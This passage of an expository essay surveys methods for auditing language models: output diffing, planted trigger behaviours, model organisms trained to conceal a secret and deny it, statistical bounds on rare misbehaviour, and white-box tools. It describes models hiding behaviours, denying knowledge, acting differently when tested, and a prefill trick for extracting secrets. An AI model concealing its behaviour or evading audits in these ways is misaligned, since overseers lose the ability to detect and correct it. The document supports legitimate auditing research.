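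Jiang and colleagues report that the sparse autoencoder found bigger differences than a language model did, at between a half and an eighth of the cost. Kempf and colleagues found a much smaller advantage when they compared the autoencoder with their own pipeline. The two methods' hypotheses were similar in frequency and accuracy overall, which suggests that the earlier result depended partly on weaker language-model baselines. The autoencoder may still cost less, because this second comparison measured the quality of the hypotheses.

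The two methods produced different kinds of description. For the Gemini preview, the language model reported that the preview used tables to organise information, while the sparse autoencoder identified more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that draw a table. For the fine-tuned Qwen model, only the language model reported that responses had become much shorter (68 tokens on average, down from 496). The sparse autoencoder detected a tendency to favour aggressive growth strategies, which fits the financial training data.

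The original method gave the reader only the responses. Kempf and colleagues gave it the prompts as well, because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?"

### Differences in log-probabilities

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares two models on the same existing text, rather than on text they generate. It records the probability that each model assigns to each word in about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and academic papers, then searches for kinds of words that one model predicts better.

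Tjuatja and Neubig represent each word by 770 numbers. Of these, 768 are an embedding of the word in its context, and the other two are the probabilities the two models assign to the word. A sparse autoencoder trained on these lists finds groups of words that are alike both in context and in how well each model predicts them. Tjuatja and Neubig give the two probabilities extra weight because the other 768 numbers would otherwise outweigh them.

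The researchers keep a group if the median gap between the two probabilities is more than 0.1 or the median gap between their logarithms is more than 1. A logarithm gap of 1 means that one probability is about 2.7 times the other. Probabilities of 0.50 and 0.65 pass only the first test, and probabilities of 0.02 and 0.06 pass only the second. The second test matters for rare words, because both models give them low probabilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then labels each group, and the researchers correct or discard labels that don't fit.

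The groups can be very specific. One contains the word "were" in conditional phrases such as "if you were", and another contains exclamation marks after emotional statements. Larger models did better on archaic spelling and dialect. Llama 2 7B and OLMo 2 7B had almost the same perplexity (a standard measure of prediction error) on the whole text, at 9.86 and 9.80, but BehaviorBox can still find contexts in which such evenly matched models differ. The chat version of Llama 2 7B had a much worse perplexity of 13.91, yet chat models did better on some kinds of dialogue.

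BehaviorBox shows which text a model predicts well, which may differ from what the model writes when a user asks a question. It also requires the log-probabilities of text that the model did not generate. *Where Do Agents Differ?* studies software agents and searches for readable rules that describe the tasks on which two underlying models perform differently.

Kempf and colleagues tried another use of log-probabilities. They looked for "fork tokens", points in a response where two models disagree strongly about what comes next, using the score

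score = KL / (H₁ + H₂)

KL is the divergence between the models' next-token probabilities, and H₁ and H₂ are their entropies, which measure how uncertain each model is. Dividing by the entropies favours points where both models are confident but expect different tokens. Kempf and colleagues had each model continue from these points 20 times. The differences were mostly trivial. For example, at one point in a mathematics answer, one Gemini version always opened the formula with two dollar signs and the other always with one.

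### Agents that write their own prompts

A fixed set of prompts can reveal only the behaviour those prompts bring out. In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team therefore built "diffing agents", language models that write their own prompts and change what they investigate as they learn more.

An agent starts by sending both models a simple request, such as one for a haiku about a rainy Monday. It can send new prompts over at most ten turns and get up to five responses per prompt from each model. Its instructions are to assume the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, to look for prompts on which its hypothesis fails, and to report no difference if the hypothesis doesn't hold up. It has to state what the difference is and when it occurs. Google DeepMind runs the agent 50 times with different starting prompts.

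The team compared several pairs of Gemini models and had another Gemini model choose the three most interesting findings for each pair. The findings they spot-checked held up.

- When a user asked for instructions for serious violence, Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline to its refusal. Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm.
- Gemini 3 Flash could write a text of exactly 37 words, while Gemini 2.5 Flash often missed the target.
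- In stories about a brave person of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash made every hero male and frequently used the name Elias Thorne. Gemini 2.5 Flash varied both name and sex.

A pipeline with 1,000 fixed prompts would probably have missed the last two, because few users ask for exactly 37 words or for many stories about brave people.

Five responses are a small sample, though. If a model does something in 10% of its responses, a sample of five is more likely than not to contain no example of it. Chance can also produce what looks like a difference between models. Suppose that 500 features of a response, such as a closing question or a bulleted list, each appear independently in half of both models' responses. On any one prompt, about one of these features would appear in all five responses from one model and none from the other. An agent that stopped there would report a false difference,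 so it has to test each hypothesis on other prompts.

Google DeepMind checked for false alarms by giving the agent two copies of the same model. The rate was generally low, and the team expects it to fall further if one agent proposes hypotheses and another tests them. Kempf and colleagues' 500 new prompts are a similar safeguard because they also separate proposing a hypothesis from testing it.

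### Planted differences

Google DeepMind also tested whether the agents could find a planted difference. The team gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction with two parts, a trigger and a behaviour. For example, the model might answer in French whenever the prompt had fewer than 30 words. Other behaviours were avoiding the letter "e" and using British English, and other triggers included a digit, a spelling mistake or an animal in the prompt. The team inserted the instruction only when a separate model confirmed the trigger was present, because even an inactive instruction can slightly change a model's responses.

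A correct trigger and a correct behaviour each earned half a point, and an overly narrow version of either earned a quarter. The agents often got full or partial marks. In the French example, one agent received full marks for reporting that the model answered in French if the prompt was shorter than about 175 characters. All 50 starting prompts had fewer than 30 words, so the agent must have tried longer ones to find the limit. In another run, the trigger was a spelling mistake, which none of the starting prompts contained. The agent reported only that one copy avoided calling itself Gemini, and scored zero.

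The agents were much better at identifying behaviours than triggers. Google DeepMind cautions that this may only reflect the examples the team chose. But triggers may also be harder to identify in general, because an agent can see the behaviour in a single response but has to rule out everything else the prompts have in common to find the trigger. If a model answers a short question about two cats in French, the cause could be the cats, the number two or the question's length. Auditors therefore have more reason to trust an agent's description of what a model does than its description of when the model does it.

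The team then tested whether having a second model for comparison helps. It gave a nearly identical agent access to only the altered model. Because a single-model agent could often spot obvious behaviours, the team planted subtler ones, such as making responses about 10% longer or changing the usual indentation in Python code, for instance from four spaces to two. The diffing agent, which had access to both models, did better in almost every combination of trigger and behaviour.

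In one case, the team had altered a model to change its indentation when the prompt mentioned an animal. The diffing agent correctly reported that one model indented by two spaces and the other by four, but did not mention animals. The single-model agent reported that the model called almost every dog and cat in its stories Barnaby, which may well be true but was not the change the team had made. Two-space indentation is unremarkable by itself, and only comparison with the unaltered model shows that it is new.

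### The assumption that neither study found

Kempf and colleagues and Google DeepMind both tried their methods on the same model organism, and neither found the behaviour it was built to have. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) created the organism in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* by fine-tuning Gemma 2 9B to assume that the user is female but deny knowing the user's gender. The training data contained 500 personal questions whose answers depend on gender, such as how much iron to eat, with answers suited to a woman. Further examples taught the model to keep the secret. The researchers also added at least ten times as many unrelated conversations so that the training would not leave obvious traces in the model's activations.

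The model learned the assumption. On two-option questions whose right answer depends on the user's gender, it scored about as well as an ordinary Gemma model that had been told the gender, while the original model scored close to chance without that information. But Cywiński and colleagues warned that the resulting behaviour often looks harmless, which makes the secret hard to discover from responses.

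Kempf and colleagues' pipeline found that the fine-tuned model gave shorter answers (97.3% accuracy, 83.0% frequency), repeated itself more, and invented facts more often. Google DeepMind's agents also found that its answers were short and had little formatting, that it no longer mentioned being an AI when responding to people in danger, and that it solved logic puzzles without showing its working. These differences seem to be real, and they are side effects of the fine-tuning.

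Kempf and colleagues concluded that the assumption hardly ever appeared in the responses they had collected. They first confirmed that the model made it when asked questions like "What should I wear to a wedding?". Then they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how likely each of the 1,000 WildChat prompts was to reveal an assumption about gender, and only 57 were well suited. They collected 200 responses to each of these from both the original and the fine-tuned model, and a judge found the assumption in fewer than 7% of responses from either. The original model's rate was slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. They repeated the test with 513 of the most suitable prompts from a pool of almost 20,000 and got the same result.

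A rate of 7% on 57 prompts means the original set of 1,000 would contain about four responses with the assumption. Even if the pipeline had grouped them together, it would have found about as many from the other model, so bad luck with the prompts does not fully explain the failure. The fine-tuned model seems to make the assumption mainly on personal questions like those in its training data.

The judge was also unreliable on this point. Two responses about packing for Morocco recommended modest clothing "especially for women", but the judge decided that only one assumed a female reader. Such errors could hide a small difference between the models, though probably not a large one.

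Google DeepMind blames the model organism instead. The team suspects that many model organisms have unintended changes that are easier to notice than the intended one. A reader of the post proposed a likely cause. The training answers about gender are short, plain paragraphs, unlike Gemma's usual style, so the model learned to write that way. The reader suggests fine-tuning the model on its own answers to a wider range of questions, written while its instructions state that the user is female. That should preserve its style and change little except its assumption about the user's gender.

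The two explanations are compatible, and both are probably needed to explain Google DeepMind's result. Its agents weren't limited to a fixed set of prompts, so they could have asked what to wear to a wedding. But each run ends once the agent confirms one difference, and the short answers are visible from the first prompt, so an agent has little reason to try questions about clothes or health.

The organism probably wasn't the only cause of the poor result. Developers' ordinary fine-tuning can also change a model's style, and an auditor looking for a hidden behaviour can't ask them to remove every side effect first. Cywiński and colleagues' own auditor, a small language model, could often guess the secret using techniques such as writing the opening words of the model's answer ("My secret is:") and letting it continue. But that auditor only had to choose between male and female, while the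 diffing methods had to discover that there was a secret and that it concerned the user's gender.

Better model organisms would at least make the tests fairer. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes newer ones built on Qwen 3.6 27B. In a published example, the model writes in its private reasoning that it knows the user is female, then denies this in its answer.

Other proposals would change the search. Kempf and colleagues suggest choosing prompts likely to bring out the behaviour of interest, but an auditor must first guess what that behaviour might be. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes generating text in a way that exaggerates the differences between a fine-tuned model and its base, which might make a faint tendency visible. The paper calls this method black-box, although the method uses the models' logits as well as their text. After each finding, an agent could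 also concentrate on responses that the known differences don't explain, as VibeCheck does. This would help it look beyond the short answers, but it would still have to try a prompt where the assumption affects the response.

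## What do outputs fail to show, and does looking inside fill the gap?

The diffing methods that missed the planted assumption about the user's gender probably used too few prompts that triggered it. Even a large test can miss a behaviour that appears on ordinary prompts if the behaviour is rare enough. Suppose a model does something harmful on one prompt in 10,000. The chance that 1,000 random prompts all miss it is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. A tester needs about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

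### What a clean test rules out

More often, a tester has already seen n responses without a single bad one and wants to know how common the bad behaviour could still be. If its true rate is p, the chance of n clean responses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so

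p ≈ 3/n

| Clean responses | Highest rate not ruled out | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

A service that answers 100 million requests a day could stay within a bound of 0.3% and still misbehave 300,000 times a day. The bound also assumes that the tester recognises the behaviour whenever it occurs. If the model that judges the responses detects only half the cases, the bound doubles to 6/n.

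Comparing two models takes even more responses. If one model misbehaves on 1 prompt in 10,000 and another on 2 in 10,000, a tester needs about 235,000 responses from each to detect the difference with 80% power.

All these figures apply only to the mix of inputs the tester sampled. Suppose a developer has trained a model to talk about basketball whenever a message begins with a certain code. If the model never does so in a million responses to ordinary messages, that limits the rate on ordinary messages to about 3 in a million, but the rate on messages that begin with the code could still be 100%. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledges, so good results on recognisable tests may not carry over to real use.

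### Equal scores from different rules

Two models can also get the same score by using different rules. For example, R. Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another (*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, 2020). The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final layer. On the standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

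The researchers then tried sentence pairs designed to expose the heuristic of answering "yes" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. A model that does this will wrongly answer that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with the subject and object swapped, the accuracy of the 100 models ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

The standard test did not reveal this because it contained few such pairs. If two rules give the same answer on 990 of a test's 1,000 questions, their scores can differ by at most 1 percentage point, because they differ on only ten questions. If a tester instead picks 1,000 questions on which the rules disagree, one rule could score 100% and the other zero.

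Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this problem "underspecification" in a 2020 paper. Many different networks fit the training data and meet the objective equally well, and accidents such as the random starting weights determine which one the developer gets. The researchers found the problem in image recognition, language and medicine. For instance, networks trained to detect eye disease performed about equally well on photographs from familiar cameras, but their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

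These results are also encouraging because they show that well-chosen inputs can separate rival mechanisms without access to the network. The tester takes two rules the model might be using and looks for inputs on which the rules give different answers. Narayanan and Kapoor did this when they gave GPT-4 composite numbers, which separated testing for primes from always answering "yes". The test also needs questions with the opposite answer, because a model that always answered "no" would get every doctor-and-lawyer pair right. The tester can add pairs in which the second sentence does follow from the first, such as "The doctor and the lawyer danced" and "The doctor danced".

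The main difficulty is that somebody has to think of the rival rules first. A low score on swapped sentences is good evidence that a model neglects word order, but a high score doesn't show what it does instead. Some mechanisms, like the two XOR circuits, also give the same output for every input.

### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block took this last possibility to its extreme in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that holds an hour's typed conversation as well as any person, using only a list of stored conversations. Two people could type only finitely many conversations in an hour, and in Block's thought experiment a team of programmers goes through them all and keeps every one in which the machine's side is sensible. When somebody types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and returns the next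 line.

No test of an hour or less could distinguish this machine from an intelligent speaker, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because all the intelligence in its replies came from the programmers. He concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends on both its behaviour and how it produces that behaviour.

The usual reply is that nobody could build the machine. Suppose only ten tokens would be sensible at each point in a conversation. A list covering 80 tokens would then need 10⁸⁰ entries, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. A network with billions of weights is far too small to hold such a list. If it responds sensibly to conversations it has never seen, it must be using regularities in language and the world.

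Block accepted that the machine was impossible in practice. His argument is about what the word "intelligent" means, so it requires only that the machine be logically possible. The objection that the list would be too large therefore doesn't refute his argument, but it does answer the practical worry that a chatbot might be a giant list. It doesn't show that the chatbot uses a general procedure, because a large collection of heuristics also takes up far less space than Block's list.

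The reply also fails for a fixed benchmark. A list of answers to 500 known questions has only 500 entries, and a model that has memorised leaked test questions contains part of such a list. The obvious protection is to test models on new questions.

### The case for access to the internals

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should not have to rely on outputs alone, which is called black-box access. In their view, such access makes it hard to develop an understanding that applies to untried inputs, can produce misleading results, and offers little help in fixing a fault. They want auditors to have the weights as well as "outside-the-box" access, meaning documentation, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

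Some of the advantages of looking inside are easy to quantify. Suppose an auditor wants to know which single-token replacement in a 20-token prompt would do most to make a model misbehave. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, there are about 2.6 million possible replacements, and an auditor with text-only access would have to try them one at a time. An auditor with the weights can estimate the effects of all of them with one calculation of the gradient (how fast the output changes as each part of the input changes). The estimates are rough, so the auditor still has to test the most promising replacements.

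An auditor with the weights can also fine-tune the model to test whether it still has an ability it normally refuses to use, or alter its activations directly to bring out failures that no known prompt triggers. Outside-the-box access, such as to training data, may be worth even more. Reading the 500 personal questions used to train the model that assumed its user was female would have revealed nearly everything an auditor needed to discover.

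Developers worry that access on this scale would leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the developer's premises or run white-box tools through an API that never releases the weights.

Much of this case is convincing even if interpretability fails, because gradients and fine-tuning work on networks that nobody understands. It is less clear whether tools that try to explain a network's internals can find things that good prompting would miss. To find out, researchers have to test both methods on models whose hidden behaviour they already know.

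### Training a model to describe its own changes

In one such test from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to report how fine-tuning had changed them. (This is a different Goel from the one whose team developed CAPA.) The weight difference is a model's fine-tuned weights minus its original weights. It contains everything the model learned in fine-tuning, but as millions of numbers that nobody can read.

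The researchers made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a model, each with its own hidden topic. One version, for example, compared everything to basketball, but only if the message began with "Your SEP code is 432". Without the right three digits, it answered like an ordinary assistant. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to be added on top:

weights used = original weights + weight difference + adapter

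With the adapter in place, a model should correctly answer "What topic were you trained on?" The researchers trained a single adapter on 4,660 of the versions and tested it on the other 100. They compared it with black-box methods, in which another model tried to guess the topic from the fine-tuned model's answers. A language model scored each guess from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical).

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-4B |
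|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model directly | 1.21 | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| Ask 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 | 1.82 | 1.55 |
| Ask 20 questions, each with the secret code | 4.73 | 4.72 | 4.62 |
| Use the adapter | 4.76 | 4.71 | 4.82 |

The adapter did about as well as an auditor who already knew the code, and far better than one who didn't. It also worked on a type of trigger that wasn't in its training data, an invisible character in the message, scoring 4.66 and 4.58 for Qwen3-4B depending on the character's position. This is good evidence that examining a model's internals can reveal a behaviour that ordinary sampling would almost never bring out.

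On a second task, the advantage was much smaller. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100 news stories that all expanded the same headline, and a new adapter had to recover that headline. The adapter scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B. Asking the model for a short news story and having another model summarise the result scored 3.65 and 4.11. This behaviour had no secret trigger, so one well-chosen prompt revealed most of it.

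The method has severe limits so far. An adapter trained to report topics was almost useless for reporting headlines, and vice versa. On Qwen3-4B, the headline adapter scored 1.22 on topics, compared with 1.21 for asking the model directly. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of change to look for would therefore not know which adapter to train. Most tests also used small, compact weight differences. When fine-tuning changed all the weights, the topic score fell to 2.75 for Qwen3-4B but stayed at 4.58 for Gemma3-4B.

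The researchers also trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic. For each of five models, the adapters got none of the 100 test cases right, about what guessing would achieve with 1,000 possible codes. Google DeepMind's diffing agents, which used only outputs, were also better at finding behaviours than triggers. Goel and colleagues suggest that a network may recognise a code through a process that is hard to reverse, much as a computer can check a password without storing it in readable form. They admit this is partly speculation.

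### Comparing the internals of unrelated models

An adapter of this kind requires the original model, or at least many fine-tuned versions of it. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a method for comparing models with different designs and developers. The method builds on the crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features from the activations of two models. An ordinary crosscoder tends to treat every feature as common to both models, so it misses features that only one model has. The new version has three lists, one for shared features and one for each model's own features.

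The researchers checked the most interesting features by amplifying or suppressing them while the model wrote. They compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but it discussed it when the researchers suppressed this feature, and it made strongly pro-government statements when they amplified it. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they found a feature for refusing copyrighted material. Suppressing it made the model attempt the lyrics of "Bohemian Rhapsody", with poor results, and amplifying it made the model treat a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe as copyrighted.

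A third feature, in Llama, was for American exceptionalism. Amplifying it made the model assert American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect. The model can evidently write such text, but this result gives no reason to think the feature influences its normal answers to the same question. Suppressing a feature is usually a better test of that influence than amplifying it.

When the researchers repeated the comparison five times, the method found the Communist Party feature every time and the American one four times. With only five attempts, a perfect record is compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%. Anthropic also warns that a single comparison can produce thousands of features, and perhaps only a small fraction of them matter for safety. The researchers had not yet tried the method on frontier models.

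These examples don't show that the method finds what outputs would miss. The team looked at Qwen partly because other researchers had reported that a DeepSeek model refused questions on topics sensitive to the party, and anyone can discover such refusals by asking. The method's advantage may be that nobody has to think of the question first. To measure this, researchers would need to run an output-based method, such as Kempf and colleagues' pipeline, on the same pairs of models and compare the differences each method found.

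### Finding the sycophantic model from its weights

A language model can also try to read another model's weights without any special training. Takehi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks and asked what the networks did. Using weights alone, Astra failed in all four attempts to tell which of two small language models was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with the user regardless of the facts. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 in November 2026.

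Kundu fine-tuned three pairs of Gemma 3 270M models on questions that came with a hesitant suggestion from the user. In each pair, one model learned to give the correct answer and the other to give the suggested one. Claude received the weights of both models, randomly labeled X and Y. It could do calculations on the weights in Python but could not run either model. It identified the sycophantic model in all six attempts, two for each pair.

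Claude worked out which token each attention head would promote after attending to a given token. In one model of each pair, some late heads copied answer labels such as "B" or "3" much more strongly. Claude reasoned that a sycophantic model has to repeat the label the user suggested, but noted that an honest model has to produce a label too, and put its confidence at only 70 to 75%.

In a second round, Claude could also write up to 15 texts and see which parts of them each model's attention heads attended to. It was again right six times out of six, and more confident. In every run it also named a head that Kundu later confirmed attended much more to the user's suggestion in the sycophantic model. The heads Claude had named from the weights alone failed this check in every run, but the check measures attention, so it could not test Claude's claim about copying.

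Random guessing would get all six answers right one time in 64. But Claude named the same head in both attempts on each pair, so Kundu treats the evidence as closer to three correct answers out of three, which guessing would produce one time in eight. Claude also had the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back, which it needed to see which labels a head copied. The original study doesn't state whether Astra had them, so the two models' results can't be compared fairly.

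Testing outputs would have settled the question much faster. The sycophantic models always agreed with the user, while the honest ones agreed with a wrong suggestion 16 to 23% of the time. If an honest model's answers are roughly independent, it would accept five wrong suggestions in a row less than once in a thousand tries. The experiment shows that weights contain readable evidence of a behaviour, but an auditor would rarely choose to look for sycophancy by reading weights.

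Kundu's other experiments show that an investigator who reads weights can reach a confident conclusion from expectations that have little to do with the weights. Claude did recognise all ten untrained networks, and in three small character-based language models it included the most important copying head in its answer in all 15 runs. But when asked what language these models had been trained on, it answered "English" all 15 times, although one had learned Python code and another romanised Japanese. When Kundu trained networks to control four simple simulations, Claude named "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts, because Kundu had accidentally given every network the same numbers of inputs and outputs as that simulation.

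### Internal tools against good prompting

Measuring what an internal tool adds requires comparing it with the best use of outputs on the same model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) points out that many earlier tests did not make this comparison. If asking the model would have revealed its hidden rule, a tool's success in finding that rule is weak evidence that the tool adds anything.

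One study fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario, the input lists ten facts about a request, and the rule might be to break a safety policy only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models were also trained to explain their true rule, a third were trained to give a false explanation based on other facts, and a third were not trained to explain it. GPT-5.1 then tried to work out each model's rule from ten of its decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool. Another model used GPT-5.1's version of the rule to predict the remaining decisions.

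When the models' explanations were truthful, prompting for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When explanations were missing or false, gradient-based tools raised prediction accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. The analysis suggests that most tools mainly showed which facts the model had read, while gradients also indicated which ones affected its decision.

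Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any tool can add:

gain in best possible accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the information, in nats, that the tool provides about the model's decision beyond the input, the ten examples and any explanation. The result of a fair coin toss provides about 0.69 nats. If the tool only repeats what the outputs already reveal, I is 0 and so is the gain. A gain of 5 points requires at least 0.005 nats, so the better tools may have supplied very little information about each decision.

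The ten examples were random, which probably made the black-box auditor's task harder than necessary. An auditor who could choose the inputs might change one fact at a time and see when the decision changed, as in the tests that separate rival rules. The comparison is therefore better for ranking the tools than for measuring what outputs can reveal.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave the auditor much more freedom. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to disclose it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right.

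| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus many samples of what the model expects a user to write | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many generated openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

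The three most successful tools all use only outputs, but none of them can be used in an ordinary chat window. They succeeded largely because a second model wrote many varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own openings or texts, it did no better than with ordinary conversation.

White-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. The rate hardly changed on models that had learned from example conversations. On models with stronger training against confessing, tools that had helped elsewhere often made the agent less successful.

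Sheshadri and colleagues found that even when a tool turned up good evidence, the agent sometimes ignored it, could not separate it from noise, or failed to turn it into a correct guess. A more capable agent might therefore get more out of the same tools. The result fairly measures how much these tools helped this agent, but it doesn't show how much information the activations contain.

Whether looking inside helps also depends on the behaviour being audited. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested auditors on models with planted biases in a clinical setting. All three white-box tools it tried helped uncover biases about race, but steering lowered the auditor's score on biases about age by 0.21. Black-box audits succeeded more often on models that put their bias into words (a correlation of 0.79). This fits *Pando*, where internal tools helped only when the model's own explanations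 did not.

### Neither approach is highly reliable

Neel Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. The reasoning is that a deceptive AI could produce whatever outputs its testers wanted to see, but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. In a 2025 essay written in a personal capacity, Nanda rejected this view, arguing that it recognizes the flaws of output tests but overlooks equally serious flaws in interpretability.

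Current tools fail to reproduce part of a network's activations, and a dangerous mechanism could lie in that part. If researchers look for a circuit that produces deception and don't find one, they may have overlooked it. When n sampled outputs contain no failures, researchers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on inputs sampled the same way is below about 3/n. Nobody can calculate a similar bound for a search of the internals that finds nothing. Several explanations may also fit the same network.

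Nanda also thinks output-based methods have more potential than critics assume. Testers can have a second model read an AI's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. They can edit that reasoning so that the AI appears to have concluded it is not being tested. They can also question many copies separately and look for contradictions, or set up tempting situations that could reveal an AI's goals. Some of these methods require more than the usual black-box access, since a public service may not show the reasoning or let testers edit it.

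He concludes that neither approach will be highly reliable for systems far more intelligent than people unless there is a breakthrough. He thinks developers should use both in a portfolio. He is less sure about a future in which AI systems do most of the research. For less advanced but still dangerous systems, he expects imperfect methods to add a good deal of safety.

Combining test methods is most useful when they fail on different cases. Suppose output tests miss 20% of dangerous models and internal tests miss 40%. If the failures are independent, only 8% of dangerous models pass both. If every dangerous model that passes the output tests also passes the internal ones, the internal tests add nothing and 20% still pass both. None of the studies described here measured this overlap on commercial models.

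The methods can also support each other. Lindsey's team used steering to weaken Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. The researchers still judged the model by its outputs, but changing its activations made the test more informative. Casper and colleagues could accept most of Nanda's argument, since an auditor without access to the internals cannot assemble a portfolio that includes both methods.

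Results from model organisms may also underestimate how much internals would matter for commercial models. Companies put far more effort into making their chatbots sound friendly and harmless than researchers put into training a model organism, so a commercial model's outputs may be a worse guide to what produces them. Its internals might then be more reliable evidence, unless the developer has also trained the model to pass tests of its internals.
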